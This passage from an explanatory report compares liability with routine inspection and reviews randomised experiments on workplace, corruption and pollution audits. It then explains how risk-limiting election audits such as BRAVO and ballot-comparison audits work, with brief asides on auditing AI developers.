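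Victims may not sue because they don't know what harmed them, because the harm appears decades later, or because it is spread so thinly that nobody finds it worth suing. The fraud cases are a good test because the victims were organisations that had nearly always identified the culprit. According to ACFE, only 25% of them filed a civil suit, though 82% of those suits ended in a settlement or a judgment for the victim. Of all the victims, 56% recovered nothing and only 15% recovered everything. People with a disease that may have come from a factory's waste can expect to do worse.

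These two weaknesses multiply. In the example above, a company with assets of $3 million would take the precaution if it were certain to be sued, because its expected payment would be $300,000. A company that could pay in full but had a one-in-four chance of being sued would also take it, because its expected payment would be $250,000. But a company with $3 million in assets and a one-in-four chance of being sued expects to pay only $75,000, so it skips the precaution.

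A liability system costs money mainly after harm occurs, while inspectors must be paid every year. If 1,000 companies have a total of two accidents a year and each lawsuit costs $500,000 to resolve, the lawsuits cost $1 million a year. Inspecting every company annually at $10,000 a visit costs $10 million. This difference seems to be the best argument for waiting, at least when accidents are small. Inspecting a random tenth of the companies would cost $1 million, but whether that is enough depends on how the other companies respond.

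The first and last conditions usually favour liability, and the other two favour regulation when harms are very large or hard to trace. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* describes societies' choices between the two as, broadly, "socially rational". That may give legislatures too much credit, since they often acted only after a disaster, but it is a reasonable explanation of why plumbers, for example, are not routinely audited.

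### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had a more general objection to precaution. *Searching for Safety* (1988) contrasts anticipation, which means predicting dangers and preventing them, with resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers once they appear and to recover from them. Wildavsky thought modern societies relied too much on anticipation.

One reason to wait is that people are bad at predicting what will go wrong. A society that defends itself against a hundred imagined dangers will waste most of the effort on ones that never happen, and may have little left for a danger nobody imagined. Money, knowledge and spare capacity help against both kinds. Another reason is that precautions can themselves do harm. A rule that nobody may try anything new until it is proven safe also blocks discoveries that would have made people safer. Patients can die waiting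 for a good medicine as well as from taking a bad one, and the deaths from waiting are much harder to see.

This is a serious argument against demanding proof of safety before use, but a weaker one against routine checks of a system that is already running. An official who bans a product has to predict what it will do, while an engineer who tests a safety valve only has to find out whether it is stuck now. Auditors still need some foresight, because they mostly find the kinds of fault they have thought to look for.

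Resilience often depends on routine checks. Safety valves, standby generators and backup copies of data help people cope when something goes wrong, but all of them can fail without anyone noticing. If the boiler described earlier were never tested, its valve would stick after ten years on average and the pressure would rise dangerously about twenty years later, causing an explosion roughly every 30 years. With yearly tests, there would be an explosion about every 400 years, and engineers would have some 40 stuck valves to learn from for each one. Wildavsky valued trial and error because it produces knowledge, and routine checks produce more of it with less harm.

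People can also learn from a failure only if they survive it. Trial and error works well when many people try different things on a small scale, because others can learn from one person's mistake. If everyone depends on the same system, a mistake in it can harm all of them before anyone learns from it. Wildavsky accepted anticipation where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. The difficult case is a catastrophe that people can neither predict well nor survive. In that case, poor foresight is a reason to distrust an audit that finds no problems, but it does not make waiting safer.

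### Conditions that favour each approach

| Condition | Favours waiting | Favours routine checks |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Victims notice the harm quickly | The fault stays hidden until it does serious harm |
| Victims | They know the cause and can complain safely | They are scattered, afraid, unaware or dead |
| Knowledge | The operator understands the risk best | The risk takes outside expertise, or the operator avoids finding out |
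| Ability to pay | The operator can pay for the worst likely harm | The harm could far exceed the operator's assets |
| Chance of a suit | High | Low |
| Cost of checking | High compared with the harm | Low, or a sample is enough |
| Foresight | Nobody knows what to look for | A test exists for the likely faults |
| Scale of failure | Small, local and reversible | Large, shared or irreversible |

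Few high-stakes systems are suited to liability alone or regulation alone. A frontier AI developer, for example, knows more about its own models than any regulator, which favours liability, but it could conceivably cause more harm than it could pay for. Liability alone would then be too weak a deterrent, and a regulator that wrote all the rules would get many of them wrong.

Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) concludes that combining regulation with liability is generally better than using either alone. In the model, regulation alone fails to reduce risk by the right amount because the regulator knows too little, and liability alone fails because injurers may escape a suit or be unable to pay. A compulsory minimum standard restrains the companies that have little to fear from a lawsuit, while the threat of a lawsuit gives the others a reason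 to exceed the minimum. The regulator can therefore set the minimum lower than it would without liability.

Complaints and routine checks also inform each other. A company that receives several tips about one department knows where to send its auditors, and if a random audit finds fraud in departments with no tips, the company knows that its hotline is not working. This is one reason elections have both audits and recounts, and aviation has both scheduled maintenance and accident investigations. Because complaints are urgent and routine checks can always be postponed, an inspectorate may end up sending all its staff wherever the latest complaint came from, and so return to reactive oversight. To prevent this, it has to reserve part of its budget for routine checks, however many complaints come in.

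## What randomised experiments on inspections found

Inspectors usually go where they expect trouble, so their records are a poor guide to what inspections achieve. Suppose they visit only a region's worst factories, which have ten injuries a year each, while the others have four. If each visit prevents one injury, the inspected factories still have nine, and a simple comparison of the two groups would make it look as if inspections more than double the number of injuries. Comparing each factory with its own past can make inspections look more effective than they are, because inspectors often come after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway. Choosing which factories to inspect by lottery avoids both problems, because the two groups then differ only by chance before the inspections.

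### Injuries at work

California's workplace safety agency chooses some of the firms it inspects at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that had no random inspection, using data from 1996 to 2006. Injury rates fell by 9.4% in the inspected firms relative to the others, and injury costs fell by 26%. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 2% to 16% for injuries and 8% to 40% for costs. (These ranges assume that the published bounds are logarithms, because the estimates are not at their midpoints otherwise.) The study found no sign of harm to employment, sales, credit ratings or firms' survival.

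A US Department of Labor review rated the study's causal evidence "moderate", although Scientific American's *Job Killer?* quotes Toffel calling the programme "a perfect natural experiment". The study was a careful comparison rather than a true experiment, because the researchers did not have the list from which the agency drew its lottery and could not tell which firms had entered and lost. Instead, they compared inspected firms with uninspected ones in the same industry and region. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip a firm that the lottery had picked, so a few of those firms may have ended up in the comparison group. Injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes a large bias less likely.

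The same three researchers later studied a lottery in which they could identify the workplaces that weren't chosen. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ran an inspection programme for workplaces with two to four times the national average injury rate, and often chose among them at random. The study covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010, and the researchers registered their main analysis in advance. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, reports that being chosen reduced serious injuries, meaning those that kept somebody off work, by 3% over four years. The p-value was 0.07, which narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold. If inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time.

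The 3% figure understates the effect of an inspection, because only about 80% of the chosen workplaces were inspected and OSHA also inspected 24% of the others within the next three years. The lottery raised the chance of an inspection by about 56 percentage points, and dividing 3% by 0.56 gives a little over 5% per inspection. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates the effect at 9%, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years. The 3% figure is still better evidence of whether inspections work at all, because the researchers committed to that analysis before seeing the results.

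Even a small effect may be worth paying for. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400 and, by Arnold Ventures' conservative estimate, prevented 0.8 serious injuries. That is about $4,250 per serious injury prevented, not counting what employers spent on improvements.

A randomised study can miss the effect of inspections if firms in the comparison group are inspected too. The Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research organisation, describes two randomised studies of targeted inspections, of which only the first found a benefit. In the second, firms outside the programme were much more likely to have been inspected recently than in the first, so the study may have partly compared inspected firms with other recently inspected firms.

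Trials like these will also underestimate the benefit of inspections if uninspected firms improve after hearing what happened to an inspected one. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about workplaces that had broken safety rules, using a cutoff to decide which cases to publicise. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff as a substitute for random assignment, since cases just above and just below it should be much alike. Other workplaces improved their compliance so much after a press release that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to achieve the same result.

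### Theft from public funds

Officials who steal from a building project can also bribe its auditors, so more audits might just spread the stolen money among more people. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested this in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a road with public money. The villages normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction began, some villages, chosen at random, learned that an audit was certain and that the auditors would read their findings aloud at an open village meeting.

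To measure theft, Olken's engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyed local prices and wages. They also built four short test roads to find out how much material is normally lost without theft. The missing money was the difference between what a village said it had spent and what the road should have cost.

On average, 27.7% of the money for the roads was missing in villages without the promise of an audit and 19.2% in villages with it. The difference of 8.5 percentage points has a standard error of 4.4 and a p-value of 0.058. When Olken included culverts and other small structures, the difference rose to 9.1 points, with a p-value of 0.034. In one version of the analysis, which compares villages only within the groups used for the lottery, the difference for the roads is 4.8 points and is not statistically distinguishable from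 zero. But that version effectively drops about a quarter of the groups. A reduction of about eight points is a fair summary, though the true effect could be much smaller.

The engineers measured the roads before the final audits, so the villages were responding mainly to the threat of an audit. The threat was credible, because auditors had already visited one village in each subdistrict during construction. But it was fairly weak, because the problems auditors found, in 90% of villages, were mostly poor paperwork, such as missing receipts or a badly kept ledger, which would not support a prosecution. The audits seemed to work best where the village head faced an election within two years. In those villages, only about 6% of the money was missing.

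Some officials may have switched to a kind of corruption that the auditors did not check, giving jobs to relatives. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid jobs on the road than in other villages, and relatives of village officials were eight points more likely. About 30% of all households had these jobs. Olken considers favouritism the likelier explanation, but honest officials might also have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard.

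An audit cost $335 and reduced theft by about $468 per village, so it paid for itself even without counting the benefits of a longer-lasting road. But the experiment lasted for only one project, and Olken warns that auditors who return to the same villages year after year may become easier to bribe.

Olken also tested a version of the fire alarm. In some villages, the researchers handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and in others they added anonymous comment forms. The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but missing spending fell by only two or three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Theft of wages did fall, probably because workers came to defend their own pay. The comment forms reduced missing spending by five to nine points if schools distributed them, but not if neighbourhood heads did, apparently because the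 heads gave them to people who liked the project.

*Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) reanalysed the experiment and found that invitations and comment forms had a large effect in villages without an audit and none in villages with one. It argues that a credible audit discourages people from monitoring for themselves. If so, adding together the expected benefits of audits and complaints will overstate their combined effect.

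Brazil's federal government uses a lottery to choose municipalities and audit their use of federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% of its usual level and made later legal action 20% more likely. The study covers 1,949 municipalities from 2006 to 2013, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*. The fall in corruption was much smaller than in Olken's study, where the drop of eight percentage points was about 30% of the money that would otherwise have gone missing. This makes sense, because the Indonesian officials knew that an auditor was coming, while the Brazilian mayors knew only that one had come before.

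Avis and colleagues also fitted a model of politicians' choices to their data. In the model, most of the reduction comes from politicians seeing a greater risk of penalties other than losing votes, such as legal action. That conclusion depends on the model's assumptions as well as the lottery. *Audits and Bureaucratic Corruption* found that more municipal employees left their jobs after an audit, and attributed the resignations to fewer opportunities for corruption rather than a greater risk of dismissal.

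A separate Brazilian experiment temporarily raised the yearly risk of being audited by about 20 percentage points. Zamboni and Litschig (2018), in *Audit risk and rent extraction*, estimate that this reduced the share of audited money involved in procurement corruption by about 10 percentage points, and the proportion of purchases with evidence of corruption by about 15 points. They detected no change in patients' ratings of basic health care or in whether cash benefits went to people who qualified.

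### Who picks and pays the auditor

In Gujarat, a state in western India, heavily polluting plants have had to submit yearly audits since 1996. Each plant chooses and pays a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures the plant's pollution and reports to the state regulator. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar firms that filed false reports, but these safeguards achieved little. Taking the measurements properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants in the ordinary system paid about 24,000 for an audit, so many auditors had probably not taken all the measurements.

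*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different way of assigning and paying auditors at 473 plants over two years. In a randomly chosen half, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers', from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

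Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also repeated auditors' readings at plants in the ordinary system, which those auditors did not expect. For particles in chimney smoke, the auditors had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely passed about 29% of readings. The new arrangement reduced that share by 23 percentage points (standard error 4), or about 80%.

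Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit when the plant had not chosen or paid the auditor, so better auditors do not explain the improvement. These firms counted as third parties under both arrangements. This is the best experimental evidence that independence depends on who controls an auditor's selection and pay. The same question arises when AI companies hire their own auditors.

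More honest reports also led to cleaner plants. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants with assigned auditors, with a standard error of 0.10. But the share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. Part of the estimated reduction is due to a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine.

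The dirtiest plants probably responded most because of how the regulator usually penalised pollution. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. A very dirty plant therefore risked far more from an honest report than one slightly over the limit.

Because the researchers introduced the reforms together, we cannot tell from the experiment which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, so that pay probably helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. The reforms may also depend on each other. If auditors are paid more but nobody repeats their readings, they can pocket the extra money, and an auditor who is assigned at random but paid too little will still skip the measurements.

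Plants in both groups knew the audit dates in advance, so they could run their cleaning equipment harder on those days. About 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit in a given year. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors over a longer period. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but they call these figures "far from definitive".

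### More inspections, little more compliance

While this experiment was under way, the same researchers and regulator ran another, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). It doubled how often the regulator's own staff inspected a randomly chosen group of plants, and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues reported that these plants were more than twice as likely to be cited for violations. But the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, with emissions at least five times the limit.

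The extra visits went to the wrong plants, because the regulator's own choices were much more concentrated. When it chose where to inspect, half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues estimated that these inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. The estimate comes from simulations using a model fitted to the experiment, not from a direct comparison of the randomised groups. The regulator's choices did better in the simulations even though its inspectors had poor information about pollution, so better measurements should make their choices more useful.

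The American evidence also supports targeting. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit was likely to prevent the most. Inspecting the workplaces expected to have the most injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

Random inspections also help regulators learn where inspections work, a benefit these comparisons leave out. The OSHA researchers could estimate this because a lottery had sent inspectors to many kinds of workplace. A regulator that only follows its suspicions may not notice when they are out of date, so it makes sense to send most inspectors where the expected benefit is greatest and to inspect a smaller random sample to test those expectations.

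### Why the results differ

The experiments differed greatly in how much they changed the chance and the consequences of being caught. In Indonesia, the researchers raised the chance of an audit from 4% to 100%, and officials faced a public reading of the findings. In Gujarat, doubling the inspections mostly meant more visits to plants whose violations the regulator would not have punished severely, so even if the chance of punishment doubled, it remained small.

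The auditor reform reduced pollution by making audit results harder to falsify, without adding to the three visits each plant had a year. The two Gujarat experiments still differ less than a simple contrast between honest checks and frequent checks would suggest, because the auditor reform did not measurably increase compliance with the limits either. It reduced pollution at the dirtiest plants, which the extra random inspections tended to miss.

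On the whole, the experiments support routine checks when people expect them, cannot easily corrupt them and have something to lose from a bad result. Adding checks without improving any of these conditions seems to do little. No single experiment varied each condition separately, so this conclusion comes from comparing studies in different countries and industries. A trial that gave some plants more frequent audits, others independent auditors and others heavier penalties would be a much better test.

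### Rare catastrophes

All these experiments measured common harms, such as injuries, theft and everyday pollution. Suppose a fatal explosion happens once in 10,000 workplace-years and inspections halve that rate. A trial would need roughly 920,000 workplace-years to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, enough for about 46 explosions in the uninspected group and 23 in an inspected group of the same size. The OSHA trial covered about 53,000 workplace-years, enough for about four explosions.

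A drop in common harms also does not show that rare ones have become less likely. Guard rails prevent falls, for example, but not explosions from corroded gas pipes. An inspection programme that reduces injuries by 9% might reduce explosions by more or not at all, and it could increase the risk if managers moved maintenance staff from the pipes to the guard rails before each visit. In a mild example of the same problem, the Indonesian officials may have hired more relatives when auditors began checking materials.

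Researchers in Indonesia and Gujarat could tell whether checks worked by digging up the road or measuring the smoke again. There may be no such measurement for a catastrophe that has never happened. The experiments can still help design the checks, because an auditor who depends on the plant for work has the same reason to overlook a corroded pipe as an illegal smoke reading. But they cannot show how much the checks reduce the chance of an explosion.

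## How election results are checked by random sample

When voters mark paper ballots and scanners count them, officials can check the reported winner by reading the same ballots by hand. Reading them all takes a long time, since Californians alone cast 13.7 million ballots in the 2008 presidential election. In a risk-limiting audit, officials read a random sample and read more only if the sample leaves doubt about the winner. If the reported winner is wrong, the audit has a fixed minimum chance of correcting the result, whether the cause was a programming mistake, a broken scanner or fraud.

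### From the paper to the full count

Officials first have to establish that the paper ballots are reliable enough to audit. They check the seals and custody records, and compile a manifest listing every batch of ballots, its size and where it is stored. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) gives the example of 71,026 ballots in 350 batches. The manifest's total should match the number of ballots in the reported results, because the sample cannot include a ballot that is missing from the manifest.

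Officials also lock in the machine results before they choose the sample, so that nobody can adjust the results to match the sample. The Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026) explains that a Georgia official posted a digital fingerprint of the file of machine tallies in June 2026. Any later change to the file would give a different fingerprint.

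Somebody then rolls a ten-sided die 20 times in public to produce a 20-digit number, called the random seed. Colorado's seed in 2025 was 54023377576816319259, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025). Software with published code turns the seed into a list of ballots. The list is unpredictable before the rolls, but anybody can use the seed and the code to reproduce it afterwards.

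Election workers fetch the listed ballots and read them by eye. They use a stopping rule to decide whether the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. If it isn't, they draw more ballots, and if the evidence is still too weak, they count every ballot by hand. The hand count replaces the reported result.

Most American states still use an older kind of audit that checks a fixed share of machines or precincts. California's counties, for example, count the votes again in 1% of their precincts. That can be far too little to check a close race and far more than a landslide requires. Sampling whole precincts is also inefficient. Lindeman and Stark point out that an auditor can learn almost as much from 100 ballots drawn individually as from 100 whole precincts.

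### What the risk limit means

The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct the outcome if the outcome is wrong. With a limit of 5%, officials will correct a wrong outcome at least 95% of the time.

The risk limit is the maximum chance that an audit will miss a wrong result, though people often misread it as the chance that the final result is wrong. That chance also depends on how often the machines name the wrong winner, which the limit does not measure. If they do so in one contest out of 1,000, an audit with a 5% limit misses at most one in 20 of those errors, so at most one final result in 20,000 is wrong. The audit cannot turn a correct result into a wrong one, because officials change the outcome only after a full hand count.

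"Outcome" here means who won. Machines and people both misread the occasional ballot, and an exact tally of several million votes is practically impossible.

### The BRAVO test

*BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012) describes a test that needs only the paper ballots and the reported result. In a contest between two candidates, s is the reported winner's share of the valid votes. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and draws ballots at random. Each ballot for the reported winner multiplies the score by 2s, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 2(1 − s). The audit stops when the score reaches 1 divided by the risk limit, which is 20 for a limit of 5%.

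The score compares how likely the ballots drawn so far would be if the reported vote shares were right with how likely they would be if the race were tied. A score of 20 means they would be 20 times as likely if the reported shares were right.

With s at 0.60, a ballot for the winner multiplies the score by 1.2 and a ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.8. Seventeen ballots in a row for the winner would be enough to stop the audit. More typically, six of every ten ballots are for the winner, and each such set of ten raises the score by only 22%. After 90 ballots for the winner and 60 for the loser, the score is 20.5, so the auditor should expect to read about 150 ballots. With s at 0.52, the multipliers are 1.04 and 0.96. Each ballot then changes the score much less, and the auditor should expect to read about 3,750.

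The size of the electorate hardly affects how many ballots must be checked. Lindeman and Stark calculate that roughly 97 ballots, about 24 of them from Los Angeles County, could have confirmed Barack Obama's victory in California in 2008, using a similar test with a 10% limit. Across 255 state presidential contests between 1992 and 2008, BRAVO would have needed a median of 307 ballots.

Very close contests can require large samples. Florida's margin in 2016 was about 1.2 percentage points. According to *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020), officials using BRAVO would have needed to draw 96,608 ballots for a 90% chance of finishing in one round. The newer test the paper proposes would have needed about half as many.

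BRAVO can also lead to unnecessary counting when the winner's true margin is smaller than reported. Suppose the winner's reported share is 60% and the true share is 54%. The right candidate won, but the score tends to shrink because it grows in the long run only if the true share is above about 55%. The audit will then probably end in a full hand count that confirms the reported winner. *ALPHA* (Stark, 2022) avoids much of this extra counting by estimating the winner's share from the ballots already drawn instead of relying on the reported figure.

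### Why the auditor can stop at any time

If the contest was really a tie, each ballot is equally likely to multiply the score by 1.2 or by 0.8, which average 1. The score then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays a fair game. If more than one gambler in 20 could reach $20 and stop, those gamblers alone would hold more than $1 for every player who started, which is impossible in a fair game. So the chance that the score ever reaches 20 during the audit is at most 5%. Stark's formal proof uses a theorem Jean Ville published in 1939.

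If the reported winner actually lost, the game is worse than fair and the chance is smaller. If a candidate reported to have 60% of the vote actually received 45%, the chance is at most one in 400.

An auditor who ran a standard 5% test after every batch of ballots, and stopped the first time the result passed, would approve wrong outcomes much more than 5% of the time. Sequential tests such as BRAVO avoid this problem, which also makes them suitable for experiments on AI models.

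### Checking ballots one at a time

Some voting systems keep a record of how they read each ballot. Auditors can then draw a ballot, read it and compare their reading with the machine's. This is called a ballot-comparison audit, and it requires checking far fewer ballots than an audit without such records.

A wrong outcome requires many misread ballots. If the machine turns a vote for one candidate into a vote for the other, the margin changes by two votes. With a reported margin of 4%, the machine must have misread at least 2% of the ballots for the reported winner to be wrong. By the rule of three, a random sample of 150 ballots with no misread ballots rules this out with 95% confidence. *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters* (Appel, DeMillo and Stark, 2020) gives a slightly more cautious rule for a 5% risk limit, which is to divide 7 by the margin. Here that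 gives 175 ballots.

BRAVO is harder because it has to distinguish a 52% share from a 50% share, and random variation in the sample can easily hide the difference. Halving the margin doubles the number of ballots to check in a ballot-comparison audit but quadruples it in BRAVO. The table gives approximate numbers of ballots for a 5% limit, assuming the machines counted correctly.

| Reported result | Margin | BRAVO | Ballot comparison |
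|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 40% | 20% | 150 | 35 |
| 55% to 45% | 10% | 600 | 70 |
| 52% to 48% | 4% | 3,750 | 175 |
| 50.5% to 49.5% | 1% | 60,000 | 700 |

Mistakes found in the sample make the audit longer, and serious ones lengthen it more. Lindeman and Stark describe a contest in which 10,000 people vote and the winner leads by 500 votes. With a 10% risk limit, the audit can stop after 96 ballots if none contains an error. If the machine counted one vote for the winner on a ballot that a human reader finds invalid, their formula requires 124 ballots. If the machine gave the winner one vote that belonged to the runner-up, the formula requires 236, because a properly working scanner should almost never make that mistake.

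The practical drawback is that somebody has to find one particular sheet of paper among millions and match it to its computer record. Where the machines report totals only for whole batches, officials compare batches instead, which means counting far more paper.

### The record so far

California has required audits of its counts since the 1960s, but fewer than half of the states required them in 2008. MIT Election Lab reports that by August 2026, 36 states required a traditional audit and seven required a risk-limiting one. The Texas secretary of state's office says 16 states use risk-limiting audits (Radcliffe, 2026, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*). The higher figure may include states where these audits are optional or experimental, since MIT Election Lab also lists six states that have run pilots and three that let officials choose the method, which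 would bring its total to 16.

Colorado authorised pilot risk-limiting audits in 2009, ran the first statewide one in 2017, and has held one after every statewide election since. In November 2026 the state said that none of these audits had found a discrepancy caused by voting equipment not working as designed (Focal News, *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says*, 2026). That statement does not cover human error. In one year's audit, statewide races had no discrepancies, but several counties found some in local races (The Journal, *Colorado’s ballot machines tallied votes accurately, postelection audit finds*). In such cases, Colorado can order further rounds of auditing or a full recount.

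Georgia's first big test came in 2020, when Joe Biden led Donald Trump by about 14,000 votes out of five million. The 0.3% margin would have required such a large sample of batches that officials decided to count every presidential ballot by hand. The hand count confirmed that Biden had won, though his lead shrank when officials added several thousand ballots missing from the first count. Workers in a handful of counties had mistakenly left some ballots unscanned or failed to upload a memory card. A sample drawn only from the scanned ballots would not have included the unscanned ones, so officials have to account for every ballot before they sample any.

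In 2024 Georgia's counties checked 442 batches of ballots from the presidential election, and 381 matched the machine totals exactly. The rest differed by amounts the state considered normal for hand counting, according to Georgia CEO's *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting System Accuracy* (2024).

Georgia audited 20 contests from the November 2026 midterms, compared with two from that year's primary. Workers read 1,050,204 ballots in 600 batches. About 300 of their 1.5 million readings (0.02%) differed from the machines', and all 20 outcomes stood (Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026)). Auditing whole batches requires reading many more ballots than comparing ballots individually, which would have taken about 70 ballots for any one contest with a 10% margin.

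Texas began its first compulsory statewide risk-limiting audit the same month, after five years of pilots. The audited contests included the Senate race, which the Democrat James Talarico had won by 12 percentage points. With a 5% risk limit, BRAVO would need about 400 ballots to confirm a lead of that size.

A clean result from one of these audits is stronger evidence than most clean audit results, because the chance of detecting an error follows from the random draw and does not depend on the auditors' past success. If the scanner count had given the wrong winner in one of these contests, the audit would very probably have led to a full count. This assumes that the paper ballots record the votes correctly.

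### Whether voters believe the result

Officials also want audits to reassure the public. Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, thought the 2026 audits were not really needed but wanted the public to be sure of the result, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026).

There is limited evidence that audits increase public confidence in elections. In survey experiments published in 2024, Jaffe and colleagues found that the way officials conducted an audit affected Americans' confidence more than the size of the discrepancy it found. Who ran the audit and how they announced the result both mattered. If these findings are right, a badly run audit of a perfect count could reduce confidence more than a well-run audit that finds a few errors. But respondents were judging descriptions of audits, not reacting to their own candidate's defeat in a real election.

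Reactions in Texas suggest that the mathematics does not persuade everyone. Lara Logan, a former television correspondent, called the audit "worse than useless" because it examined only some of the votes. The activist Joe Oltmann, who has promoted disputed claims about the 2020 election, wrote that "a dice roll is not an audit." They have the statistics wrong, because the dice prevent anyone from steering the audit away from a problem. The method still has a real weakness, because its guarantee depends on a probability argument that many voters have never seen, whereas anyone can understand a full count.

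### Paper that may not record the voter's choice

The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Post-Election Tabulation Audits* (2024) lists three requirements for an election based on evidence. Officials must collect trustworthy evidence of what voters intended, protect it, and show that the outcome agrees with it. A risk-limiting audit covers only the last requirement.

Where voters use a ballot-marking device, a touchscreen computer that prints a completed ballot, it is disputed whether the paper reliably shows their choices. A faulty or hacked device could print a vote for the wrong candidate. Appel and colleagues argue that no audit can detect this, because the auditors would read the same wrong name as the scanner did.

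Voters can check the printout, but many do not. At a Tennessee polling place in 2018, about half of them did not look at it, and the others spent an average of four seconds on a ballot with at least 18 choices. In another study, researchers ran a simulated polling place where the devices altered one vote on every ballot, and only 6.6% of voters told a poll worker that something was wrong.

In an example from Appel and colleagues, a voting device changes 5% of the votes, which shifts the margin by ten points. If one in ten of the affected voters checks carefully and half of those notice the change, one voter in 400 overall will ask for a new ballot, and the device will still shift the margin by 9.5 points. Officials can do little with the complaints, because voters cannot prove what the screen showed. If one complaint per 400 voters were enough to cancel an election, a small group could cancel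 one by lying.

Testing the devices beforehand does not solve the problem either, since software can pass a test and then misbehave, as the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did. Officials could test some devices at random during voting, but Appel and colleagues calculate that this would take an impractical number of tests. Even if a test exposed a fault, nobody could work out who had won, and the only remedy would be a new election.

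They conclude that voters who can mark a ballot with a pen should do so. They want voting systems to be "contestable", meaning that any software fault that changes the outcome leaves evidence the public can see, and "defensible", meaning that officials can convincingly show that a correct outcome is correct. Hand-marked paper ballots meet both standards if they are kept secure and properly audited.

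Many voters with disabilities can use ballot-marking devices without help, and the devices do not leave faint or stray marks. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that a check of every ballot image from an earlier Georgia election found 87 discrepancies, nearly all from unclear marks on absentee ballots. The state attributed ballot errors to hand marking in a press release titled *New Georgia Audit Reveals Every Ballot Error Came from Hand-Marked Ballots*. But clearer marks do not answer the objection, because an audit of this kind would count a ballot with the wrong name legibly printed on it as a match.

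The argument shows that such an attack could succeed unnoticed, not that one has ever happened. It is still a good reason to prefer ballots marked by pen, because a software fault can affect every ballot in a state, while a voter who marks the wrong oval affects only one.

### Custody, local contests and the voter rolls

The second requirement is good custody of the ballots. Without it, Lindeman and Stark write, a risk-limiting audit "might be mere theater". Some states check custody in a separate procedural audit of the forms, seals and equipment tests, but only Mississippi requires one.

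Most contests on a ballot get no risk-limiting audit of their own. Georgia normally audits one race (Georgia Recorder, 2026), and Colorado selects certain statewide and county contests to audit. Auditors can record the other votes on the ballots they draw, but Verified Voting's *RLA Methods* (2020) advises care with such results, because the sample may be too small to settle a close local race. Auditing a local contest means checking a larger share of its ballots. A race with a 4% margin needs about 175 ballots in a comparison audit whether five million people voted or 500, and 175 is about a third of the ballots in the smaller race. Small contests are also easier to steal, since a few altered votes can decide them and few voters remember whom they chose for county commissioner.

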